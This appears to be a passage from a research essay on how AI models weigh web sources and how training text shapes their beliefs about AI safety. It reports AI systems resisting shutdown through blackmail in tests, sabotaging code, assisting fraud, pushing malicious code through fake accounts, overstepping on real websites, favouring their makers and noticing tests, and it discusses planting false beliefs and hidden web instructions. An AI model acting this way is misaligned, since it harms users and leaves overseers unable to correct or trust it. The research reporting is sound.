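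Zhou and colleagues then split the task in two. The model first read only the record and wrote a profile of each peer. It then received the new question, the peers' answers and the profiles it had written, but not the record. In some versions, it also earned a reward for naming the reliable peer.

| Training of Qwen 2.5 3B | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, reward for right answers | 73.0% | 75.7% |
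| One stage, plus reward for naming the reliable peer | 62.2% | 55.4% |
| Two stages, reward for right answers | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| Two stages, plus reward for naming the reliable peer | 81.1% | 89.2% |

The extra reward did harm when the task was done in one stage, because the model guessed who was reliable from the current answers instead of from the record. In two stages it couldn't do this, because it had to name the peer before it saw those answers. Fact-checkers do something similar when they look up a website before reading its article.

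Larger models benefited without any training. In a harder version, one peer was right and three gave wrong answers with subtle errors in their reasoning. When Gemini 3 Pro was given only the peers' final answers, on a set of only 40 science questions, it got 36 right without the record and all 40 with the two-stage method.

Relying on a track record also creates a weakness. When the researchers swapped the peers' roles, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy with the two-stage method fell by more than 40%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the risk that someone could build a reputation by publishing accurate pages for a year, then use it to spread one false claim.

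Web sources also rarely answer the same questions. If a model can check a site's other claims, it could use them to build a rough record of the site's accuracy. On Saini's page, it might detect that speculation about the Samsung phone is restated as fact a few lines later, and lower its credibility rating for the source before assessing the fifteenfold figure.

### What training rewards now

Developers have trained many models to search, but the published rewards for this training rarely depend on whether a source is reliable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists rewards for matching the right answer, for searching again and for reaching the answer in few steps. It also lists one called "evidence quality", which depends on how closely a model's answer matches the right one when the model answers from the retrieved evidence. This favours pages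 that contain the right answer, regardless of who wrote them.

Two methods come closer to checking sources as fact-checkers do. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes an extra reward for thorough reasoning backed by citations, available only when the agent's final answer is correct. *SOAR* (2026) describes a reward for agents whose evidence matches the source they say they used. Both should make an agent's work easier to check, but an agent that openly relied on a vendor's blog could still earn the full reward for matching its stated source.

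Another approach is to train a model to score reliability from a page's text alone. In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) took scores for news sources from three rating organisations, damaged copies of articles in various ways, and lowered the scores for those copies. Misspelling common words reduced a score to 85% of the original, and changing or deleting the numbers halved it. On 500 recent articles, the model's scores were off by an average of 0.10 on a scale from 0.1 to 1. That is a good result for a model with a billion parameters, but much of the task was to detect visible damage. If someone changed "fifteen times" to "thirty times" on Saini's page, the correct score under this scheme would halve, though nothing in the text would reveal the change.

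### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training. It tells Claude to be appropriately sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites, but to trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty. It also mentions "how to evaluate and weight search results with differing levels of reliability" as a possible subject for more specific guidelines. Anthropic may use some of its guidelines in training without publishing them widely, so outsiders can't tell how detailed its advice on sources is.

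The same document lists vague answers and unnecessary disclaimers among the things Claude should avoid, which in effect discourages blanket scepticism. A model that attached a warning to every web page would break this part of its guidance while following another.

The April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warns that a third party may mislead a model, for example through malicious instructions hidden in a website. A rule against obeying such instructions doesn't protect a model from false claims. Saini's page contains no commands, so a model could follow the rule and still repeat the fifteenfold figure. The October version (2025) adds a commitment that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, but this is more a goal for the answer than a method for judging sources.

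### A reward for discernment

A reward that pays only for doubt will produce a model that doubts everything. Suppose a developer trains a model on planted falsehoods and sets the reward at 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to a claim. The alternative is to mix in an equal number of true claims and use 1 − (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Igoe and colleagues used this reward to train models to weigh biological evidence. Three simple strategies would earn these average rewards:

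| Strategy | Reward for doubt, false claims only | Reward for accuracy, half true and half false |
|---|---|---|
| Give every claim 80% | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Give every claim 10% | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Give true claims 80% and false ones 20% | 0.80 | 0.96 |

A reward for doubt gives a higher score to a model that rejects everything than to one that can tell true from false. With a reward for accuracy, the model that can tell true from false scores well ahead, followed by one that believes everything and then the one that rejects everything.

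The mix of sources in the training data matters as well as the mix of claims. In the first section's example, a claim that starts at 10% should rise to 47% if a careful source makes it and to 12% if a vendor's blog does. If the right probability is q, a model that gives p loses on average (p − q)² more than one that gives q. A model that always gives 5% therefore loses only 0.005 more on the blog but 0.18 more on the careful source. Training only on bad websites would barely penalise this habit.

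The same arithmetic shows how much checking is worth. If the reader can't tell whether a page is a careful source or a blog, and gives each an even chance, the best answer is 22%. Finding out which it is moves the answer to 47% or 12% and raises the expected reward by about 0.025. If one search settles the question, the check is still worth making with a penalty of 0.01 per search, but a penalty of 0.03 would teach the model to skip it. Rewarding searches regardless of the result would teach the model to search every time.

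A developer could combine this with the two stages of Zhou and colleagues. The model would first receive only the name and address of a source, search for its record and estimate how often it is right. It would then read the claim and give a probability. The training claims should be ones that the model can't judge from memory, such as new measurements whose results come out later. They should include true claims from obscure sites and false ones from respected sites, in realistic proportions, because otherwise the model could learn to trust famous names.

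Nobody seems to have published a test of this combination, and some results suggest that it would be hard. Yang and colleagues trained three models by rewarding right answers, whether the search results were correct or false. One model then adopted fewer false answers, but the other two adopted slightly more. Training the models to prefer responses that resisted false results helped all three, but the largest improvement was 4.7 points and came with a 1.7-point loss in accuracy when the search results were correct. Neither method required the models to give a probability or research the source, which may be why they achieved so little. A model might also need practice in each technical field, because little of the skill carried over between fields in the biology experiments.

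### Who checks the checkers?

Someone could also have copied or planted the web pages a model uses to check a source. Schlichtkrull acknowledges that each background check would need its own check, and so on. He concludes that his method can establish trust only for a user who already trusts some sources, and suggests letting users decide how many levels of checks to explore.

Much of this research relies on the same few raters. The DRAGUN assessors cited one of them, Media Bias/Fact Check, for their answers about *The Verge*, Schlichtkrull took his reference texts from it, and Chandra and colleagues gave it the largest weight in their scores. Media Bias/Fact Check had reports on 29 of the 40 sources in Schlichtkrull's human evaluation, and nine of those reports were incomplete. Its coverage of software vendors is probably much worse.

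Checking is still worthwhile despite the regress, because each level can matter less than the one before. Suppose a page calls a source reliable, and genuine reviewers say this about 90% of reliable sources and 10% of unreliable ones, for a likelihood ratio of 9. If there is a 30% chance that the source planted the review, and planted reviews are always positive, the ratio falls to (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3), or about 2.5. Investigating the reviewer might cut the chance of planting to 5%, which would raise the ratio to 6.2, and another round that cut it to 1% would raise the ratio to 8.3. Further rounds could never raise it above 9, so a sensible checker would soon stop.

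This works only if each round brings in independent evidence, such as the reporter's account of the Employment Policies Institute. Even a perfect search for the source of the fifteenfold figure would end at the 1981 course notes, with no data to check.

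## How does web text shape what models believe about AI safety?

The text a model trains on can change how the model behaves. Researchers know much less about how that text shapes the model's factual claims about AI safety, the study of how to stop AI systems from causing serious harm.

A model trained on many articles saying that AI systems resist being shut down might repeat that claim to users, say that it too would resist, or resist when someone tries to shut it down. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, the model could learn from the articles that resistance is a real problem and help engineers prevent it, or it could treat the articles as a guide to how an AI acts and resist shutdown itself.

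What a model says is only a rough guide to what it does. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities that models state with the actions they take when a prompt specifies how sure they must be before acting. The stated probabilities were directionally correct, but the actions didn't always match them. Rewording the instruction also shifted the threshold at which weaker models acted, though the strongest models mostly avoided this.

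A model's idea of who it is can also affect how it behaves. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would sabotage cancer research in a made-up scenario. The model behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name.

### Why sources on AI safety are hard to judge

Findings about AI safety go out of date quickly. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude Sonnet 4.5 later reached a blackmail rate near zero. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) then described four other failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Two web pages that disagree about whether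 leading models blackmail people could therefore both have been accurate when they were published.

The usual marks of quality are also less useful for AI safety research, because much of it first appears as preprints or as posts on forums and company blogs. These often include methods and reservations that press reports leave out. In a review of the assumptions behind claims about AI escaping human control, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil point out that such worries were once confined to science fiction. They now shape serious debate, so a claim is not true or false just because it sounds like a film plot.

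Many of the best-informed sources have something to gain or lose. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude did things it shouldn't have on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form, and calls their real-world impact minimal. Anthropic makes both claims on the same page, but they deserve different weights, which a single reliability score for the company would not give them. Suppose a company would publish such a list with probability 0.5 if the incidents happened and 0.01 if they didn't. The list then has a likelihood ratio of 50. If the company would call the impact minimal with probability 0.95 when that is true and 0.5 when it isn't, the reassurance has a ratio of only 1.9.

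### Three stories and where they came from

In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained chatbots to negotiate with one another. The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) reported fairly calmly in June that the bots had drifted away from English, so the researchers had to adjust the model. By the end of July, viral headlines claimed that engineers had panicked and pulled the plug, or had stopped "a Skynet scenario before it begins". The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) collected some of these headlines. According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), an Australian television channel called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency".

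The real reason was that the researchers wanted bots that could talk to people, as Mike Lewis, one of them, is quoted saying in The Independent. eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* notes that the researchers could have awarded the bots points for using English. Dhruv Batra, another Facebook researcher, said they had reprogrammed the bots to use only English (Sneha, 2017, *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI*). The bots also learned to feign interest in an item so that they could later appear to make a sacrifice by giving it up. This result bears on AI safety, but none of the headlines in The Logical Indian's list mentions it.

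**The rogue drone.** In 2023, the Royal Aeronautical Society published a report on an air combat conference where Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke. Willison (2023), a software developer, copied the key passage onto his blog. According to the passage, a drone in "one simulated test" had learned that destroying missile sites was the preferred result, and it attacked its human operator because the operator sometimes refused permission to strike.

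No such test took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that the Society added a notice on 2 June saying that Hamilton had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton said the Air Force had never run the experiment.

The Air Force's denial alone would not have settled the matter, because it had a reason to deny the story either way. Suppose a reader gives the story a 70% chance after reading the report. If the Air Force would deny a false story with probability 0.95 and a true one with probability 0.6, its denial lowers her belief to about 60%. If Hamilton would retract a false story with probability 0.9 and a true one with probability 0.1, his retraction lowers it further, to about 14%. (This treats the two as independent, which is generous, since the Air Force employed him.)

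**Blackmail and science fiction.** The third story is only mildly distorted, and a company helped to distort it. Kutasov and colleagues considered several reasons why Claude blackmailed people in the 2025 scenarios and concluded that gaps in Anthropic's safety training were largely responsible. That training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so when Claude had to act on its own with software tools, it seems to have fallen back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. They add that it "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

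Anthropic's short version on X said the company believed that Claude had originally picked up the behaviour from online writing about evil AIs, and that its own post-training at the time had made things neither worse nor better. Gulf News then ran the headline *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. All three versions are hedged to some degree, but each successive version puts less emphasis on the gap in the company's training and more on other people's writing.

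The table shows what each credibility cue would have suggested to a reader of the popular version.

| Cue | Facebook's chatbots | The rogue drone | Blackmail and science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution's name | Believe it: Facebook did run the experiment | Believe it: the speaker was in charge of such tests | Believe it: Anthropic trained the model |
| Technical detail | Believe it: the strange language was real | Believe it: the report describes the mission and what the drone had learned | Believe it: there were experiments behind it |
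| Repetition | Believe it: many outlets ran it | Believe it: people shared it widely | Believe it: the press repeated it |
| Speaker's interests | Doubt Facebook's calm explanation | Believe it: the story embarrassed his own service | Doubt it a little: it shifts the blame |
| Earliest version | Corrects the mistake | Contains the mistake | Restores the missing caution |

Lateral reading would have made the drone story more believable at first, because a search for Hamilton's name would have confirmed that he held the right job. Only a later correction helped readers judge the story accurately. Training data can miss such corrections. A crawler that saved the Society's page on 1 June would have kept the story without the correction, while a search tool that fetched the page a week later would have found both.

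### An experiment with text about AI

Kutasov and colleagues could add good stories about AI to a model's training, but they couldn't remove the bad ones because their models had already finished pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did both in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and changing only the text about AI. The machine-learning conference ICML has since listed the paper on its website.

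Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mostly better text. There were four main versions:

- An ordinary model, trained on the text as it was.
- A filtered model. A blocklist removed most discussion of AI, along with villainous machines such as HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3% of the web text, which the researchers replaced with repeats of other pages.
- A model with extra text about misaligned AIs, meaning ones that act against the intentions of the people they work for. This text made up about 1% of the total.
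- A model with the same amount of extra text about AIs that behave well under pressure.

Other language models wrote the extra text in formats such as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and film summaries. In many of the positive documents, an AI considers a harmful action, rejects it and explains why.

To test the models, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions from publications about AI safety. Each puts an AI assistant in a situation with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its own successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the assistant's own. The misaligned option always offers something useful for many goals, such as resources or avoiding shutdown. The researchers asked every question in eight formats and swapped the order of the options in half of them.

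The extra training text covered scenarios similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no matching text for them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Model | Questions with matching text | Questions without matching text |
|---|---|---|
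| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Extra misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would score 50%, and so would one that always chose the first option, so the ordinary model's score was close to chance. Text about misaligned AIs moved that score only six points, and not at all on questions without matching text. This is rather weak evidence that gloomy writing makes models misbehave. The filtered model provides better evidence, since removing ordinary discussion of AI lowered the score by 14 to 18 points. Positive text had a much larger effect than either.

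Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with positive text 9%, a gap of 25 points, down from 36 before post-training. The model with extra text about misaligned AIs ended up better than the ordinary one, similar to the result with toxic text in an earlier section. But when the researchers added the text about misaligned AIs only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted through post-training.

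Timing mattered less for the positive text. Models trained on it throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2% for models trained on it only in a final stage of one billion tokens. The positive text also lowered average scores on seven general benchmarks by two to four percentage points.

All of this measures which action a model predicts an AI assistant will take, not whether the model believes factual claims. None of the questions covered whether AI is likely to escape human control or whether a reported incident took place.

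### How far can the result be trusted?

The score also fell from 40% to 6% on questions without matching text, so the models didn't just memorise the test scenarios. But the questions with and without matching text all came from writing about AI safety and from the same question writer, so the two sets may have much in common. Tice and colleagues accept that this similarity may be the main reason for the effect. When they used fiction instead, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a kind AI companion, the models improved far less.

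Results from Claude suggest the opposite. Kutasov and colleagues found that stories about admirable AIs reduced misbehaviour even though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. A large set of stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Perhaps a larger model can generalise from fiction when a small one can't. The stories also followed Anthropic's guidelines for Claude, so they may have been more relevant than Huckleberry Finn.

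Before Tice's experiment, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, argued in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that web text matters much less than post-training. The group observes that Claude acts like the assistant its developers trained it to be, not like the Terminator. It also describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on documents saying that Claude cheats on its tasks did cheat more, but further training on how to behave removed nearly all of the effect. Developers also now devote a growing share of computing power to training models to solve problems, which may give the models habits they did not learn from web text.

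In Tice's results, a difference of 25 points survived post-training. But that post-training was simple, with no practice on problems with checkable answers, and its safety examples mostly concerned requests for dangerous or toxic content, not AIs that deceive or seek power. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through training that rewards good results. So the claim that post-training erases all such effects looks too strong, but the effect of ordinary web text on a fully trained modern assistant remains unknown.

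The group's practical argument holds up better. It says that one more article makes almost no difference, and that if such text did prove harmful, developers could filter it out or add good examples. (The group has an interest here, since critics had told it to stop publishing. Tice's question about the successor came from a passage in one of its scenarios.) In the experiment, adding good examples worked far better than filtering, and it worked without any filtering. That matters because a model that never trained on discussions of AI risk would have trouble advising anyone about it. The filtered model even scored worse than the ordinary one on a test of manipulative and callous traits, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should act and chose more randomly.

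However, adding billions of tokens of articles and papers in which AIs behave well might also teach a model that AIs usually behave well. Slocum and colleagues planted false beliefs using far fewer synthetic documents of much the same kind. A developer could end up with a model that behaves better but underestimates the risks of other AI systems. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens.

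### What models say about the risk

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) is the best direct measurement of models' claims about AI risk. In November, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The models had no web access, so their answers came from training. He took the question word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers and asked it five times at each reasoning level the model offered.

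| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The newer half of the models agreed with one another more closely than the older half, but their estimates weren't higher. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, did give higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. More reasoning barely changed the models' estimates, though it raised the upper end of the range they gave as plausible. The answers gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause 88% of the time, ahead of competition, accidents within organisations and deliberate misuse.

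Kauk thinks these answers probably echo what people have written, including published surveys. The models mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. The models' agreement isn't necessarily a mistake, since 241 people who each averaged the same survey would also give the same number, but it would be a mistake to treat it as confirmation. A user who hears "about 10%" from five chatbots has learned little more than she did from the first, for the same reason that five copied blogs add nothing to the case for the fifteenfold figure. She may also wrongly conclude that experts agree.

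Asking one question in one wording is not enough to show that models hold a consistent belief. The wording may also have led models to repeat the survey's published results. Asking in other words and other languages would help, as would asking for decisions that depend on the risk, such as how much a government should spend to reduce it.

Models may lean in favour of AI on more ordinary questions. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models overestimated salaries for AI jobs more than for closely matched non-AI jobs. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the predicted salary by about 10%. A model's answers can therefore be pessimistic about AI's distant future and too optimistic about its present value, which is roughly the mixture one would expect from the web.

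No published experiment seems to measure how easily a web page changes a model's estimate of AI risk. The nearest evidence comes from *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, in which Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded models' positions before and after they read, searched or argued. Ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and potentially unsafe requests shifted 54.7% of GPT-5's stated positions and 24.9% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Reading long political texts had less effect, with shifts of 6.7% to 27.2% across six models, and searching the web on political subjects had the least, with shifts of 1.7% to 10.8%.

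Changes in the models' behaviour didn't always match changes in their stated positions. After web research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated positions but 9.9% of its choices in tasks where each action implied a view. These models are more than a year old, and moral and political questions rarely have a right answer that would show whether a shift was reasonable. Estimates of AI risk might shift just as easily, since they also rest more on judgement than on settled facts.

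### Who should decide which sources count?

Developers currently choose the training text, post-training examples and search tools that shape what their models believe about AI safety, and they also publish many of the claims about whether those models are safe.

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether models treat the companies that made them more favourably than other companies. The researchers gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, with prompts such as a request for context or advice. Other models then scored how favourably each answer treated the company. Some stories are less damaging than others, and some models treat every company more favourably, so the researchers adjusted for both and measured only the additional favourability in a model's answers about its own maker.

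Here is how that works with invented scores from 0 to 1. Suppose xAI's models average 0.60 on stories about xAI and 0.50 on other stories, while other companies' models average 0.45 on the stories about xAI and 0.50 on the rest. The extra kindness is (0.60 − 0.50) − (0.45 − 0.50) = 0.15. The researchers' actual estimates were:

| Company | Extra favourability towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
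| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The first four are clearly different from zero, and the last three are not. The method can't show which answers were accurate. A model that defends its maker against a poorly supported story may be right, and the fault may be that it doesn't defend other companies the same way. The stories covered all kinds of controversy, from lawsuits to billing, not just safety.

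A model's scepticism can be biased. In at least 23 answers, two Claude models said they might be being tested, typically when a story had broken after their training ended. One suggested that the user might be checking whether it would "credulously accept fabricated documents" that made Anthropic look bad. Checking for fabrication is good practice unless a model does it mainly for bad news about its maker.

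Finke and Casper don't know why the bias exists. A company could have trained it in deliberately, or accidentally by including employees' writing in the training data, or a model could have developed it by itself. At each of the four companies, the newest model was the least biased, which may mean the problem is shrinking or that newer models are better at noticing tests. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models also favour themselves when they evaluate AI technologies, so a developer that wanted neutral answers might have to train against more than one bias.

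Governments could set the rules instead, but they have aims of their own. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two hypothetical governments. One forbids chatbots to generate dangerous conspiracy theories, and the other orders chatbots to present diverse political views because it thinks they are too liberal. An official would have to decide what counts as a conspiracy theory or which views are worth including. The first rule could suppress a warning about AI safety that sounds far-fetched, and the second could lead chatbots to give a baseless reassurance as much space as a careful study.

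Giving more weight to established institutions would have meant missing the idea behind Tice's experiment. Tice and colleagues credit several online essays, including one that the researcher Alex Turner published on his own website in March 2025. Early warnings often start on personal websites. In the first section's example, a careful source should raise belief in a claim from 10% to 47%, but a rule that treats every personal website like a vendor's blog would raise it only to 12%.

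The same rule could also reinforce alarm about AI risk. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticises the attention that distant risks receive, and notes that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to safety research focused on alignment. If several institutions share funders and cite the same survey, a model that counts them separately will become too confident, though the shared funding doesn't make their research wrong. People who doubt the risk may also have no institution of similar standing to represent them.

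Authoritative sources sometimes disagree. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes tests in which the model used fake accounts to push malicious code on a real developer. It reports that Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute later disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they had realised they were in a test. A model that always deferred to the developer, or always to the government, would present the question as settled when the two organisations best placed to answer it still disagree.

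The choice of authority matters more for some claims than for others. Anyone can confirm that Hamilton withdrew his drone story by reading the notice, without an approved list of sources. But there is no record to check for the probability of extinction, and no forecaster has a relevant history, so a model's answer will depend heavily on whose estimates it counts. On such questions, a model could give the range of expert answers and say who holds each view and what they stand to gain. Someone would still have to choose the experts, but users could at least see the choice and disagree with it.
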